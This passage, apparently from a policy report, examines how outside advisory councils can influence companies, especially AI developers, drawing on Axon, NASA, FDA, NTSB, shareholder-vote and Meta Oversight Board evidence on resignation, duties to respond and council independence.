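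Axon announced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in September 2022. The new council advises on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls it independent, but an Axon executive vice-president leads it. The Markup found no public reports or operating principles on its website, and Axon would not make members available for interview. The old board's reports had also disappeared from Axon's site. Outsiders could no longer tell whether anyone was advising Axon on armed drones or what the advice was.

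The new council may still give good private advice. An executive who leads it could get answers from engineers more easily than a law professor did. But if its members objected to a product and resigned, outsiders would have no published rules or earlier reports to judge the dispute by, so the company has less to fear from such a resignation than it did in 2022.

### Face recognition returns

Axon's restraint on face recognition outlasted the board but was not permanent. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Up to 50 officers took part. They received no alerts during their shifts, and the results were meant for later analysis. Smith described the trial as early field research, not a product launch.

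The trial doesn't strictly contradict the 2019 promise, since Smith had ruled out sales only "at this time" and the board had been willing to revisit the question. But the board had wanted equal performance across groups first, and Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy, particularly for people with darker skin. Friedman, the board's former chair, was by then an outsider with no right to see the test results. He objected that the company was proceeding without enough public debate or expert scrutiny.

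Axon went six and a half years without face matching on its cameras, a substantial delay for which the board deserves some but not all of the credit. In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales of face recognition to American police and IBM left the business. Selling it on body cameras would have been unattractive for a while, whatever the board advised. The board's main contribution may have been to make Axon's position public, and specific enough for journalists to hold the company to it years later.

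### The NASA panel

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a United States government body, offers a comparison because its seats remained after the advisers left. Congress created the panel after a 1967 fire during a test of the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts. The panel reviewed safety at NASA but could not stop a flight. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired it, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the safety of the space shuttle. The following February, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board.

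In September 2003, all nine members of NASA's safety advisory panel resigned. Investigators of the *Columbia* accident and members of Congress had criticised the panel for having too little influence, and the resignations gave NASA a chance to rebuild it. Unlike Axon's advisers, who left because the company had ignored them, NASA's left partly because others blamed them for being ineffective, so their resignation was not a threat meant to stop a particular plan.

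Congress strengthened the panel two years later, though it still could not ground a shuttle. The NASA Authorization Act of 2005 directed the panel to advise Congress as well as the head of NASA, and to send both an annual report, so NASA could no longer handle the panel's warnings privately. The Act also added NASA's management and safety culture to the panel's task, and required it to assess whether the agency was following the recommendations of the *Columbia* investigation.

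The resignations were probably a minor cause of these changes. Seven people had died, and the investigators had published a harshly critical account of how NASA handled safety concerns, so Congress would have had ample reason to act even if the panel had stayed. NASA had to fill the empty seats because the law required a panel, and Congress could rewrite the panel's duties. Axon, by contrast, could let its board disappear and design a less outspoken one.

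### What limits voice

Confidentiality agreements are the most direct limit on what council members can say publicly. In January 2023, former members of Axon's council published their reasons for opposing the drones, but they could do so only because Axon had already revealed the project. Their agreements still barred them from disclosing unreleased products, and they confined the report to information that Axon had made public in press releases, statements and patent filings. If Smith had developed the drones in secret instead of announcing the plan so early, the nine members who resigned could not have explained why.

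Advisers can also leak information anonymously. This can inform the public without anyone resigning, as it did in the dispute over OpenAI's adult mode, but the company may respond by telling the whole council less. A member who speaks openly risks losing her access, and one who resigns does lose it, so her knowledge goes out of date. Two years after leaving, she can explain what worried her about an old design, but the company can reply that it has since fixed the problem, and she can't check whether that's true.

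The company also chooses who replaces the members who resign. Those most likely to resign over safety are usually those who care most about it, so a protest can leave the council with a majority more agreeable to the company. Three of Axon's twelve members had not joined the walkout, and the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drones, according to Smith. He had explained on Reddit that he gave the board no governing rights because its purpose was to bring in people sceptical of the police, and a board with real power would have needed more members who favoured the police.

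Advisers can lose their seats without resigning. The New York Times reported in February 2003 that NASA had removed five of the safety panel's nine members and two consultants in 2001. Some of them believed the agency wanted to suppress their criticism of the shuttle programme, while NASA said it wanted newer members with fresh skills. Their warnings became widely known only because *Columbia* was lost. If a company can remove a critic this quietly, she may do better to speak publicly while she is still on the council, before the leadership can present her as a disappointed former adviser.

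These limits affect what members should threaten. A promise to resign over "anything serious" is too vague to change p much. A private letter in which seven of nine members agree to leave if the company launches a product without a particular test is much more credible, because each of them would be embarrassed to back down in front of the others. The chief executive also knows she can keep them by running the test. If she launches without it, the members must resign, or she will discount their next threat.

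### Whether whistleblower law protects advisers

Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI ethics board could serve as a trusted contact for employees who discover misconduct. The board could pass their reports to the company's directors and advise the employees on how to protect themselves. In some places, however, the employees would have more legal protection than the board members.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing or gagging a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition does not mention outside advisers. SB 1047, a California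 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have expressly covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

An unpaid member of an outside council is therefore very unlikely to qualify under SB 53. A paid member could argue that she is an employee, because California law presumes that people who work for pay are employees unless the company shows otherwise. But a professor who attends two meetings a year for an honorarium would have a weak case, and she would take a serious risk by relying on it before a court had settled the question.

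The law would not protect even an employee in many of the disputes that councils get involved in. It applies only if the company has broken the Act or the danger amounts to a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A chatbot that makes lonely teenagers dependent on it would not ordinarily meet that standard. The law also does not protect someone who takes her concerns to a newspaper.

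Other American rules give advisers narrower protection. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling it about a possible breach of securities law. This would help an adviser who believed a company had misled investors about the safety of its models. Federal trade-secret law also lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Neither rule protects an adviser who publishes what she knows, or one who objects to something dangerous but lawful.

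The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, including volunteers, self-employed workers and non-executive directors who learn of a breach through their work. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act itself. An unpaid adviser could plausibly count as a volunteer. She would generally have to report to the authorities before going to the press, unless she had reason to believe that the public was in imminent danger or that the authorities would not deal with the breach properly.

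Most whistleblower laws were designed for people who could lose their jobs. An outside adviser usually has another job, and has more to fear from a lawsuit for breaking her confidentiality agreement. Her most useful protection is therefore a clause in that agreement, negotiated before she joins, that lets her say publicly that she resigned over safety, which recommendation the company rejected, and whether it showed her the evidence she asked for. She could do that without revealing how the model works.

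## A duty to respond

A council member who resigns can name the recommendation that the company rejected, but only if the company did reject one. A chief executive who dislikes the council's advice can avoid rejecting it by promising to consider it and then launching the product anyway. The members then have no refusal to object to until the product is on sale.

A duty to respond prevents the company from ignoring the council's recommendations. The company must answer in writing by a deadline and justify any refusal, though it can still refuse every recommendation.

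### From recommendation to reply

Suppose a council writes on 1 March that a company should not release a companion chatbot until its age check stops at least 98 per cent of minors. The company has 45 days to answer, so by 15 April the chief executive must accept the recommendation, accept part of it or reject it. She decides to launch once the check stops 95 per cent, and has to explain why she chose a lower threshold. She signs the answer, and the company publishes it beside the recommendation. After the launch, the council asks for the test results and finds that the check stops only 91 per cent.

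| Step | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The council writes its recommendation down | Nobody can later dispute what it asked for |
| The company must answer by a deadline | Silence becomes a breach that anyone can point out |
| It must accept, accept in part or reject | Polite interest no longer counts as an answer |
| A named executive signs the reasons for any refusal | The refusal has an author, and others can test her reasons |
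| The company publishes the exchange | Staff, customers and journalists can judge it |
| The council later checks what the company did | Outsiders can compare the promise with the conduct |

Written reasons also help the council improve its advice. If the chief executive replies that a 98 per cent standard would lock out a fifth of adults, the members may learn of a new trade-off, and they can suggest a second check for adults who are wrongly excluded. If she writes only that the company takes safety seriously, they learn that she has no better reason she is willing to publish.

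A signed refusal of the council's advice can make a wrong decision more expensive. In the earlier example, the chief executive launched at a 7.4 per cent risk of serious harm because the expected cost of that harm, $37 million, was below the $50 million cost of cancelling. Suppose she now has to sign a refusal before launching. If the harm occurred and her grounds for refusing were poor, lawsuits and lost trust would add $200 million to the original $500 million cost. The expected cost rises to 7.4 per cent of $700 million, or $51.8 million, so she cancels, even though the council's argument is no more convincing than before.

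The extra $200 million applies only if her reasons are poor. A careful refusal might even help the company in court by showing that it had considered the risk and had evidence for going ahead. The duty therefore puts the most pressure on the leadership when it can't defend a refusal. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep every answer vague and to discourage the council from writing things down.

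British company regulation uses a similar method, known as comply or explain. Since the 1990s, companies listed in London have had to state whether they follow the national corporate governance code and explain any departure from it. Shareholders decide whether the explanation is good enough. A company can satisfy the wording of such a rule with a stock phrase, so the rule has little effect unless somebody reads the explanations and can put pressure on the company over a bad one.

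### Two American boards

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents in the United States and can only recommend changes. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer each recommendation and state whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The Secretary must give a timetable for whatever the department adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The board must publish every recommendation and response in a free public database. On airline safety, the Secretary must also report to Congress each year on recommendations that the department has refused or not yet carried out, and explain any missed deadline.

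This deadline binds only the Secretary. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks other recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. The board classifies a recommendation as "Open—Await Response" until it receives an adequate reply. The board, rather than the recipient, then judges whether the action is good enough. An AI company's council could keep a similar list of its recommendations and their status without any power over the company, provided its members were free to publish it.

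The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the Secretary of Energy, whose department runs the American nuclear weapons plants. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* sets a stricter procedure, in which refusing the Board's advice starts a second round.

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The board sends a draft, and the Secretary may comment | 30 days, or longer if the board agrees |
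| The board publishes the final version, and the Secretary accepts or rejects all or part of it | 45 days, plus up to 45 more if the board agrees |
| After a rejection, the board reaffirms or revises its advice, and the Secretary makes a final decision | 30 days from the board's notice |
| The Secretary sends a plan for whatever the department has accepted | 90 days, plus 45 if the Secretary explains the delay to Congress |
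| The department completes the plan | One year, or the Secretary reports the delay to Congress |

A Secretary who wants to refuse must therefore do so twice, and must send the reasons to six congressional committees the second time. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, the decision goes to the President. The department may withhold information only from people who lack a security clearance or don't need it for their work, and it must put any denial of a written request on those grounds in writing. Both sides report such denials to Congress twice a year.

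Even when a rule is clear, someone has to insist that it be followed. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019) reports that the board gave the department until late September of that year to accept or reject its advice on safety defects at the Pantex plant in Texas. The board couldn't order repairs, but it could demand a yes or no, which is harder to put off than a request for further discussion.

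An AI company could not copy this timetable unchanged. The draft, the first answer and the final decision can take 105 days even without extensions, plus the time the board needs between them. A company might finish testing a chatbot feature and release it in that time. Advice about a launch would need a much shorter deadline, and the company would have to hold the launch until the exchange with the council was finished.

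### Partial acceptance

Britain's Climate Change Committee advises the government on its emissions targets and reports to Parliament on progress. Ministers respond to its progress reports under the Climate Change Act 2008, and their responses can be thorough. The UK government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report* (2025), which cites the Act, responds individually to each of 59 recommendations on adapting to climate change.

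Ministers can still make an answer sound more favourable than it is. *Accelerating to net zero* says the UK government was "already acting or partially acting" on all 35 of the committee's recommendations. The Scottish Government announced that it had accepted or partially accepted all 18 addressed to it. Both statements could be true even if the governments had adopted only the easiest part of each recommendation. The American transport statute addresses this problem by requiring the department to give reasons for any part it refuses.

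The committee's later checks are more informative than the totals. In June 2026 the government accepted the committee's main advice on the Seventh Carbon Budget, to cut emissions by about 87 per cent for 2038 to 2042, and Parliament passed it into law, according to Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026). The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), published the same month, found that the government's plan fell short of its 2030 target of cutting emissions by at least 68 per cent from 1990 levels. For example, ministers had removed some policy charges from electricity bills, but not enough to persuade many households to give up gas heating.

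The government accepted the committee's advice about a distant target while falling behind on a nearer one. An AI company could similarly accept the principle that minors deserve protection but postpone an expensive age check. This is easier to detect when a council recommends a specific measure and a date for it.

An open refusal can be more useful to outsiders than a partial acceptance. Holder's *'We have to be realistic'* reports that the government once rejected recommendations because it said they would "force families to make costly and burdensome changes to their lifestyles". Voters could agree or disagree with that reason because the government had stated a preference instead of using a technical difficulty as an excuse.

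### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The statutes show what recipients of advice must write, but not whether the advice changes their decisions. Researchers have studied the relationship between advice and decisions in most detail at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before deciding on a drug, the FDA can convene a committee of outside experts, who normally meet in public and vote, but it doesn't have to follow their vote.

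*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22 per cent of them. In three-quarters of these disagreements, the FDA was more restrictive than its advisers. Favourable recommendations were far more common than unfavourable ones, which gave the FDA more chances to be stricter, but it overruled the two kinds at similar rates. According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the FDA was more restrictive after 23 per cent of favourable recommendations and less restrictive after 19 per cent of unfavourable ones.

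Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, followed the decisions for longer. They studied 409 meetings about prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, and 219 of these included a vote on approving a new drug.

| When the researchers checked | FDA approved after a vote in favour | FDA had not approved after a vote against |
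|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| 30 November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The second row leaves out eight votes that committees later replaced with new ones. After one year, the FDA had followed favourable and unfavourable votes about equally often. By the end of the study, it had approved a third of the drugs that its advisers had voted against. Approval came a median of 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

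Some of those later approvals may have been reasonable, because the manufacturers had time to produce better evidence. But the FDA seldom asked the committees to review it. In 12 years it held only eight repeat votes, all favourable, and it approved the drug each time. An AI company could likewise postpone a launch because its council objected, then release the product a year later without asking the council whether the problem remained.

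High agreement doesn't show that the votes influenced the FDA. One year after the votes, the FDA had approved 135 of 215 new drugs, so a committee that voted for every drug would have agreed with it 63 per cent of the time. The real committees did much better, at 86 per cent, but they and the FDA's own scientists were looking at much the same clinical trials and would often have reached the same conclusion separately. Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may persuade the FDA or predict what it was going to do anyway, and that the FDA may arrange meetings to favour the answer it wants.

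The FDA also asked for advice less often over time. It held 50 meetings in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021, while its rate of agreement stayed roughly the same. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, suggests that the FDA protects its reputation by not going back to its advisers before a controversial reversal. The data show that it rarely went back, but they don't establish the reason. The pandemic and the work of preparing meetings may also have contributed.

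### Asking for a restriction

The FDA can follow an advisory committee's vote against a new drug by leaving things as they are, because nobody can sell the drug until the FDA approves it. When an AI company's council advises against a planned launch, the leadership usually has to act to follow that advice, because the launch goes ahead unless they stop it.

The FDA's committees face something similar when they consider new warnings, special controls or a withdrawal for a drug already on the market. Their record on these questions is less clear. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that Zhang and colleagues found disagreement after 13 of 27 such meetings. In 12 of the 13, the FDA had not taken a recommended safety measure within a year. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA had followed 23 of 26 votes on safety measures by November 2022. The studies cover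 different years and products, and Daval's team often allowed the FDA much more time to act, so it may have adopted some measures late. Both samples are small. For an AI product, though, most of the harm could happen during a year's delay.

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a committee's recommendation when its members were divided. Media coverage, statements by public speakers and members' conflicts of interest had no detectable association with whether the FDA followed the recommendation. A close vote may indicate a hard case, but it also makes it easier for the agency to defend rejecting the advice.

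In one such vote, on the cancer drug selinexor, the committee chose eight to five to wait for the results of a larger trial. The FDA approved the drug anyway in July 2019, relying partly on confidential early data from that trial, according to MedCity News. One committee member objected that the FDA should have waited until the data were public. An AI company could similarly respond to its council by citing an internal test that the council has never seen. If the company had to give reasons, the council would at least learn that the test existed and could ask for it.

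Overruling advisers without adequate justification can also damage an agency's reputation, but that risk did not stop the FDA from approving the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab despite a nearly unanimous vote against it. The dispute drew public scrutiny to how the agency used its committees, and Daval and colleagues cite it as an example of such damage.

### When shareholders advise a board

The FDA's record includes both advice it welcomed and advice it didn't. *Board of directors' responsiveness to shareholders* (Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, 2010) covers only shareholder proposals that won a majority of votes, and the directors had opposed nearly all of them. In the United States, a shareholder can ask for a vote at the annual meeting on a proposal such as making all directors stand for election every year. Almost all such proposals are recommendations, so the board may lawfully ignore one even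 if a majority supports it. A board that opposes a proposal prints its reasons in the papers it sends to shareholders before the vote.

Companies carried out 193 of these 620 majority-backed proposals, or 31.1 per cent, within a year. Some shareholders won the same vote several years running before the board agreed. Ertimur and colleagues also counted each repeated proposal only once, and found that companies eventually carried out 50.3 per cent. The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb ignored one proposal through six consecutive majority votes.

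These figures come much closer to measuring influence than the FDA's, because the boards had argued against the proposals only months before adopting them. A board might still have changed its mind for another reason. The difference between 31 per cent here and 86 per cent at the FDA suggests how much an acceptance rate can overstate influence when it includes advice the recipient already agreed with.

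Boards gave way more often once large investors began to campaign against directors who ignored votes. In 1997 boards carried out 5 of 31 majority-backed proposals. In 2003, after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals, they carried out 66 of 156, although the votes were no more binding than before. The size of the majority mattered too. Companies carried out about 24 per cent of proposals with 50 to 60 per cent support, and more than 39 per cent of those with 70 to 90 per cent.

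Personal consequences for directors may explain part of this. Outside directors whose companies carried out a majority-backed proposal were about a fifth less likely to lose their seats, and about a fifth less likely to lose seats on other companies' boards. The proportion of independent directors on a board had no detectable effect on whether the board carried out such proposals.

The directors had already published their reasons when they lost the vote. Explaining their refusal didn't settle the dispute, but it gave shareholders a position to vote against. A safety council's members have no votes, so they would need someone else, such as investors, employees or the board, to act on a bad explanation. Ertimur and colleagues also studied only proposals about corporate governance. They note that no social or environmental proposal won a majority between 2002 and 2004, and a demand to delay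 an AI product would probably be more like those proposals.

### Whether the evidence carries over to AI companies

Organizations that must respond to advice in writing may listen to it for other reasons. The Energy and Transportation departments answer to Congress, which controls their money. The nuclear safety board has a legal right to see the plants and question the people who run them. Directors who ignore shareholders can lose their jobs. None of the studies compares similar advisers with and without a duty to respond, so it is unknown how much of the effect comes from the duty itself. A company that adopted written replies without the access or the consequences could get a much weaker result.

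An AI company also faces competition, which the FDA does not. The FDA loses no customers when it delays a drug, and no rival agency can approve the drug first. A company that postpones a product may lose business to a competitor with no council, which gives it a reason to refuse its council's advice. But its investors, staff and customers can also leave, and the shareholder votes show that directors respond when ignoring advice threatens their own positions. Commercial pressure can therefore help or hinder a council, depending on who reads the company's answers.

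The duty could also change the advice. Members who know that the company will publish its answers may ask only for measures it is likely to accept, since a page of refusals makes the council look ineffective. In that case, it would be a bad sign if the company accepted every recommendation. Other members might demand something impossible to force the company to refuse it in public. An outsider could check for excessive caution by counting the recommendations that would have cost the company money or delayed its work, and seeing what happened to them.

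A company can also avoid a duty to respond by asking fewer questions, as the FDA's declining number of meetings illustrates. The two American safety boards can make recommendations on their own initiative. A council would need the same right, because otherwise the company could avoid an awkward written answer by leaving the subject off the agenda.

A company could reasonably refuse to publish a recommendation that explained how to make its model help with a weapon, but it could still be required to answer it. The nuclear safety board's statute exempts classified information from publication without removing the duty to respond. An AI company could likewise send the full answer to the council and its own directors, and publish a version without the dangerous details.

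### What a company could promise

A company could adopt most of the procedure in a published charter. It could promise to answer every recommendation within a fixed time, accept or reject each part, give reasons signed by an executive, and let the council report on what happened next. These promises would take little effort and wouldn't give the council a veto. But a company can't by itself make them as permanent as a statute. It can usually rewrite a charter it wrote, whereas the Secretary of Energy cannot repeal the duty to answer the nuclear safety board.

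A contract with the members would be harder to abandon, but they might struggle to enforce it. A missed deadline would cause them no obvious financial loss, and few unpaid advisers would want to sue. A better clause would let them act without a court. For example, it could allow the council to publish any recommendation the company hasn't answered after 45 days, marked "no reply", so that the company would have to reply to avoid embarrassment.

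An agreement with a public authority would be stronger still. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general already sets out the powers of the company's Safety and Security Committee, and a similar agreement could require a company to answer its advisory council in writing. The company would then need the authority's consent to drop the duty, and the authority could object if the company stopped replying.

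At least one company that builds AI models, Meta, has promised to respond publicly within 60 days to recommendations from its Oversight Board, though that board reviews decisions about what people may post on Meta's platforms, not the safety of new models. OpenAI has promised to meet its well-being council regularly, but that promise doesn't require it to respond to the council's advice. Other companies may have gone further in unpublished charters, but these do little for outsiders, who can't tell when a company has broken them.

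DeepMind Health's replies to its reviewers show the weakness of a single round of recommendation and response. When the reviewers asked how the company's promises would hold if its owner decided otherwise, it replied about existing contracts. Under the nuclear safety board's procedure, the reviewers could have repeated the recommendation and obtained a final decision with reasons. The owner might still have refused or reorganised the unit, but hospitals would have known that the question was unresolved.

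A duty to respond would also have cleared up much of the uncertainty about OpenAI's adult mode. The council objected in January 2026, so a 45-day deadline would have required OpenAI to explain by about mid-March why it was willing to launch despite the failures of its age checks, or why it had changed its mind. If OpenAI had cited its new business priorities, outsiders would know that the council probably hadn't stopped the project. If it had accepted the warning about emotional dependence, the council could have held it to that dated response when the company next considered a launch.

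## Who appoints, pays and can dissolve the council

A company's duty to respond to its council ends when the council is dissolved. DeepMind Health answered its review panel in writing for two years, and then a reorganisation ended the panel. Members who know that the company can close their council at any time may also soften their advice unasked. A council is independent to the degree that the company cannot close it or influence its advice at will. This independence has six main parts.

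| Part | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The chief executive picks every member | Outsiders pick the members, or members choose their successors |
| Removal | The company can drop a member whenever it likes | A member serves a fixed term and loses her seat only for misconduct |
| Pay | The company reviews each member's fee every year | A contract fixes the fee for the whole term |
| Budget | The council asks the company to approve each expense | The council holds several years' money and hires its own staff |
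| Legal separateness | The council is a name on the company's website | The council belongs to an organisation that can own money and sign contracts |
| Ending | The company can close the council by e-mail | Closing it requires the consent of somebody outside the company |

A company can give up one of these powers and keep control through another. Suppose a council has 12 members on staggered three-year terms, with four terms ending each year. If an outside panel chooses the first members but the company chooses their replacements, after two years the company will have chosen eight of the 12 without removing anyone.

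Pay is the hardest part to judge. A professor paid $5,000 a year has little financial reason to keep quiet. A six-figure salary gives them more reason, unless the company can't stop paying it. But unpaid members have less time for the work, as DeepMind Health's reviewers found.

| Body | Who chose the members | Where the money came from | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | A DeepMind founder | DeepMind, which let them spend it without approval | DeepMind or its owner |
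| Google's external council | Google | Members were unpaid | Google |
| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council | Twitter | Members were volunteers | Twitter |
| The mathematicians' advisory group on AI | Its founders | Members are unpaid | The group |
| Meta's Oversight Board | At first Meta and the co-chairs it had picked; members now propose their successors | A trust that Meta pays into | Meta can't take back money it has committed, but it can stop adding more |

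DeepMind Health's reviewers could spend and speak freely but had no control over whether their panel continued. The mathematicians control nearly everything about their own group, but OpenAI doesn't have to show them anything. Outsiders can learn very little from the word "independent" unless the company says which powers it has given up. Axon, for example, uses the word for a council led by one of its own executives.

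### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year and advise the company on subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former American deputy secretary of state. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

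The dispute was about the council's members. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Drones were already contentious at Google because staff had protested the year before against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy, withdrew four days after the announcement. Google said the council couldn't function as it had wanted "in the current environment".

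Legitimacy is different from independence. A council has legitimacy when the people affected by its advice accept its members as suitable advisers. Google's council had very little independence, and some critics complained that it would be powerless, but objections to its members brought it down before it had given any advice.

Giving Google's council more independence, through fixed terms and its own money, would not have solved its problem, because the same eight people would have stayed in office and many of Google's employees would still have refused to accept them. Gaining legitimacy with one group can also reduce a council's legitimacy with another. James's defenders could say that a technology used by everyone needs advice from conservatives too, and a council that Google's staff would have welcomed might have looked one-sided to much of the American public.

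Google could have learned of the objections sooner by publishing a list of candidates and inviting comments before appointing anyone. It could also have replaced one or two members when the petition appeared. By closing the whole council, it lost the advice of members whom hardly anyone had opposed. The employees had no formal say, but within ten days they had influenced Google more than the council ever did.

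### Twitter's council and a new owner

Twitter set up its Trust and Safety Council in 2016 to get advice on problems such as harassment, suicide and child abuse. By 2022 it had about 100 members, mostly from charities and human rights groups. They could not make decisions. In 2019 Wired reported that some members had complained of months of silence from the company.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The next day he promised a new content moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints", and said he would not make major content decisions or restore banned accounts before it met. He never convened it, and in November he restored Donald Trump's account after a poll of users. On 8 December three members of the existing council publicly resigned, warning that users were becoming less safe. Four days later, Twitter dissolved that council by e-mail, less than an hour before a scheduled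 meeting. Twitter told members that the council was no longer the best way to bring in outside views.

Twitter's council was vulnerable to a new owner because it had no contract, money or legal existence of its own, even though it had lasted nearly seven years and its members came from well-regarded organisations. Managers who set up a council may intend to keep it, but their intentions don't bind their successors. An AI company that wants its council to survive a takeover or a change of chief executive has to set it up so that the next owner can't cancel the arrangement alone.

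### The ethics board DeepMind asked for

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, news reports said that DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google never published a list of the board's members, and in 2017 the Guardian was still asking what had happened to it.

Most of what outsiders know comes from later accounts. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) says that the board met only once, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and cites Musk's former chief of staff as saying that Musk thought the board was a sham. Musk helped found OpenAI, a rival to DeepMind, the year of that meeting, so his side's account is not neutral.

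Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019) describes a much more powerful board. According to an unnamed source, a legal agreement signed at the time of the sale gave the board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created, meaning roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Both accounts can be true, since the board could have held this power under the agreement and never met to use it.

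Secrecy made it almost impossible for outsiders to enforce the promise. Journalists could not ask the members whether Google had consulted them, because nobody had named them. Google probably let the board lapse, but no member resigned publicly and outsiders had no missed deadline to point to.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta's Oversight Board is probably the strongest design that a technology company has paid for. It reviews social media posts, not AI models, but its structure is useful to anyone designing a safety council because Meta gave up several powers that Google and Twitter kept.

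Meta (then Facebook) promised its Oversight Board $130 million in 2019 and placed the money in an irrevocable trust. The trust owns a separate company that employs the board's staff and contracts with its members. Meta appointed the first trustees. Members serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice, and reportedly earn six-figure salaries for part-time work. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct, but not for their decisions in cases. If Meta dislikes a ruling, it can't recover money it has already committed, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's review of its first five years.

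The trust delays any financial retaliation by the company. If a council spends $10 million a year and its trust holds $30 million, a company furious with the council can't hurt it financially for three years, and by then the company may have a different chief executive or have forgotten the quarrel. In the third year, however, the members know that the company will soon decide whether to pay again, so they are not in a much better position than members of a council with an annual budget.

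The board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations are only advisory. If the board rules that Meta wrongly removed a post, Meta must restore it unless that would break the law. If the board recommends a rule change, Meta may refuse but must respond within 60 days. In 2024 people made 558,235 appeals to the board and it issued only 65 decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025). The 48 recommendations it made that year could affect far more people.

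Some recommendations have had visible effects. Meta used to remove most posts that called people it lists as dangerous "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". The word led to more removals than any other. The board recommended that Meta stop automatically treating it as praise, and Meta largely agreed. By the board's own measurement, the daily number of posts that contained the word and got more than 50,000 views then rose by 19.5 per cent. Wars in the Middle East could have changed how often people used the word in that period, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

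The shaheed case also shows that a company is most likely to want advice when its own staff can't agree. Meta had reviewed the rule internally for years without reaching agreement before it asked the board for an opinion. The board's answer may have settled the argument. Settling such an argument is real influence, but it depends on the company wanting to ask.

### Counting what Meta accepted

The published success rates look excellent, but they count different things.

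| Who counted | Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| The board, August 2025 | 74% of 317 | Recommendations that Meta had implemented, was working on, or described as work it already did |
| The board, December 2025 | 75% of "more than 300" | Recommendations the board calls "implemented" |
| Meta, March 2026 | 80% of 326 | Recommendations that Meta had committed to implementing, or to "exploring the feasibility" of |

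The December figure is so close to the August figure that it probably uses the same broad definition under a more flattering name. Meta's count in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) is looser still, because it includes exploring the feasibility of measures that Meta may never take. All three figures also include measures Meta would have taken anyway.

According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table it updated in June 2026, the company answered seven recommendations about AI-generated content on 8 May. It agreed to carry out three in part and none in full. It was still assessing two, said it already followed another, and refused to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. Meta could count at least five of the seven as successes under the measure behind its 80 per cent figure.

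A company can also mark a recommendation as complete without meeting the board's criteria. The board asked Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, Meta's discontinued tool for tracking posts, quick access to its replacement. The board would consider this done when Meta supplied a list of those researchers and showed that at least 75 per cent had got access within three weeks. In an appendix covering the second half of 2025, Meta marked the item "Complete" after describing improvements to its application process, although it declined to share the list, citing privacy.

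The same appendix shows that a law required some of the disclosure the board had requested. The board had asked for figures on account restrictions in each region and country. Meta closed that request by pointing to the reports it publishes under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which cover EU countries. The board asked first, but the Act would have required those reports even without the board.

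The Oversight Board checks Meta's claims for itself. A committee of its members sorts the company's progress on recommendations into seven categories, according to the board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*. One is for cases where Meta says it has acted but has published nothing to prove it, and another is for recommendations that Meta has "omitted, declined or reframed". These categories are a better guide to how much the board achieves than the headline percentage.

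### January 2025

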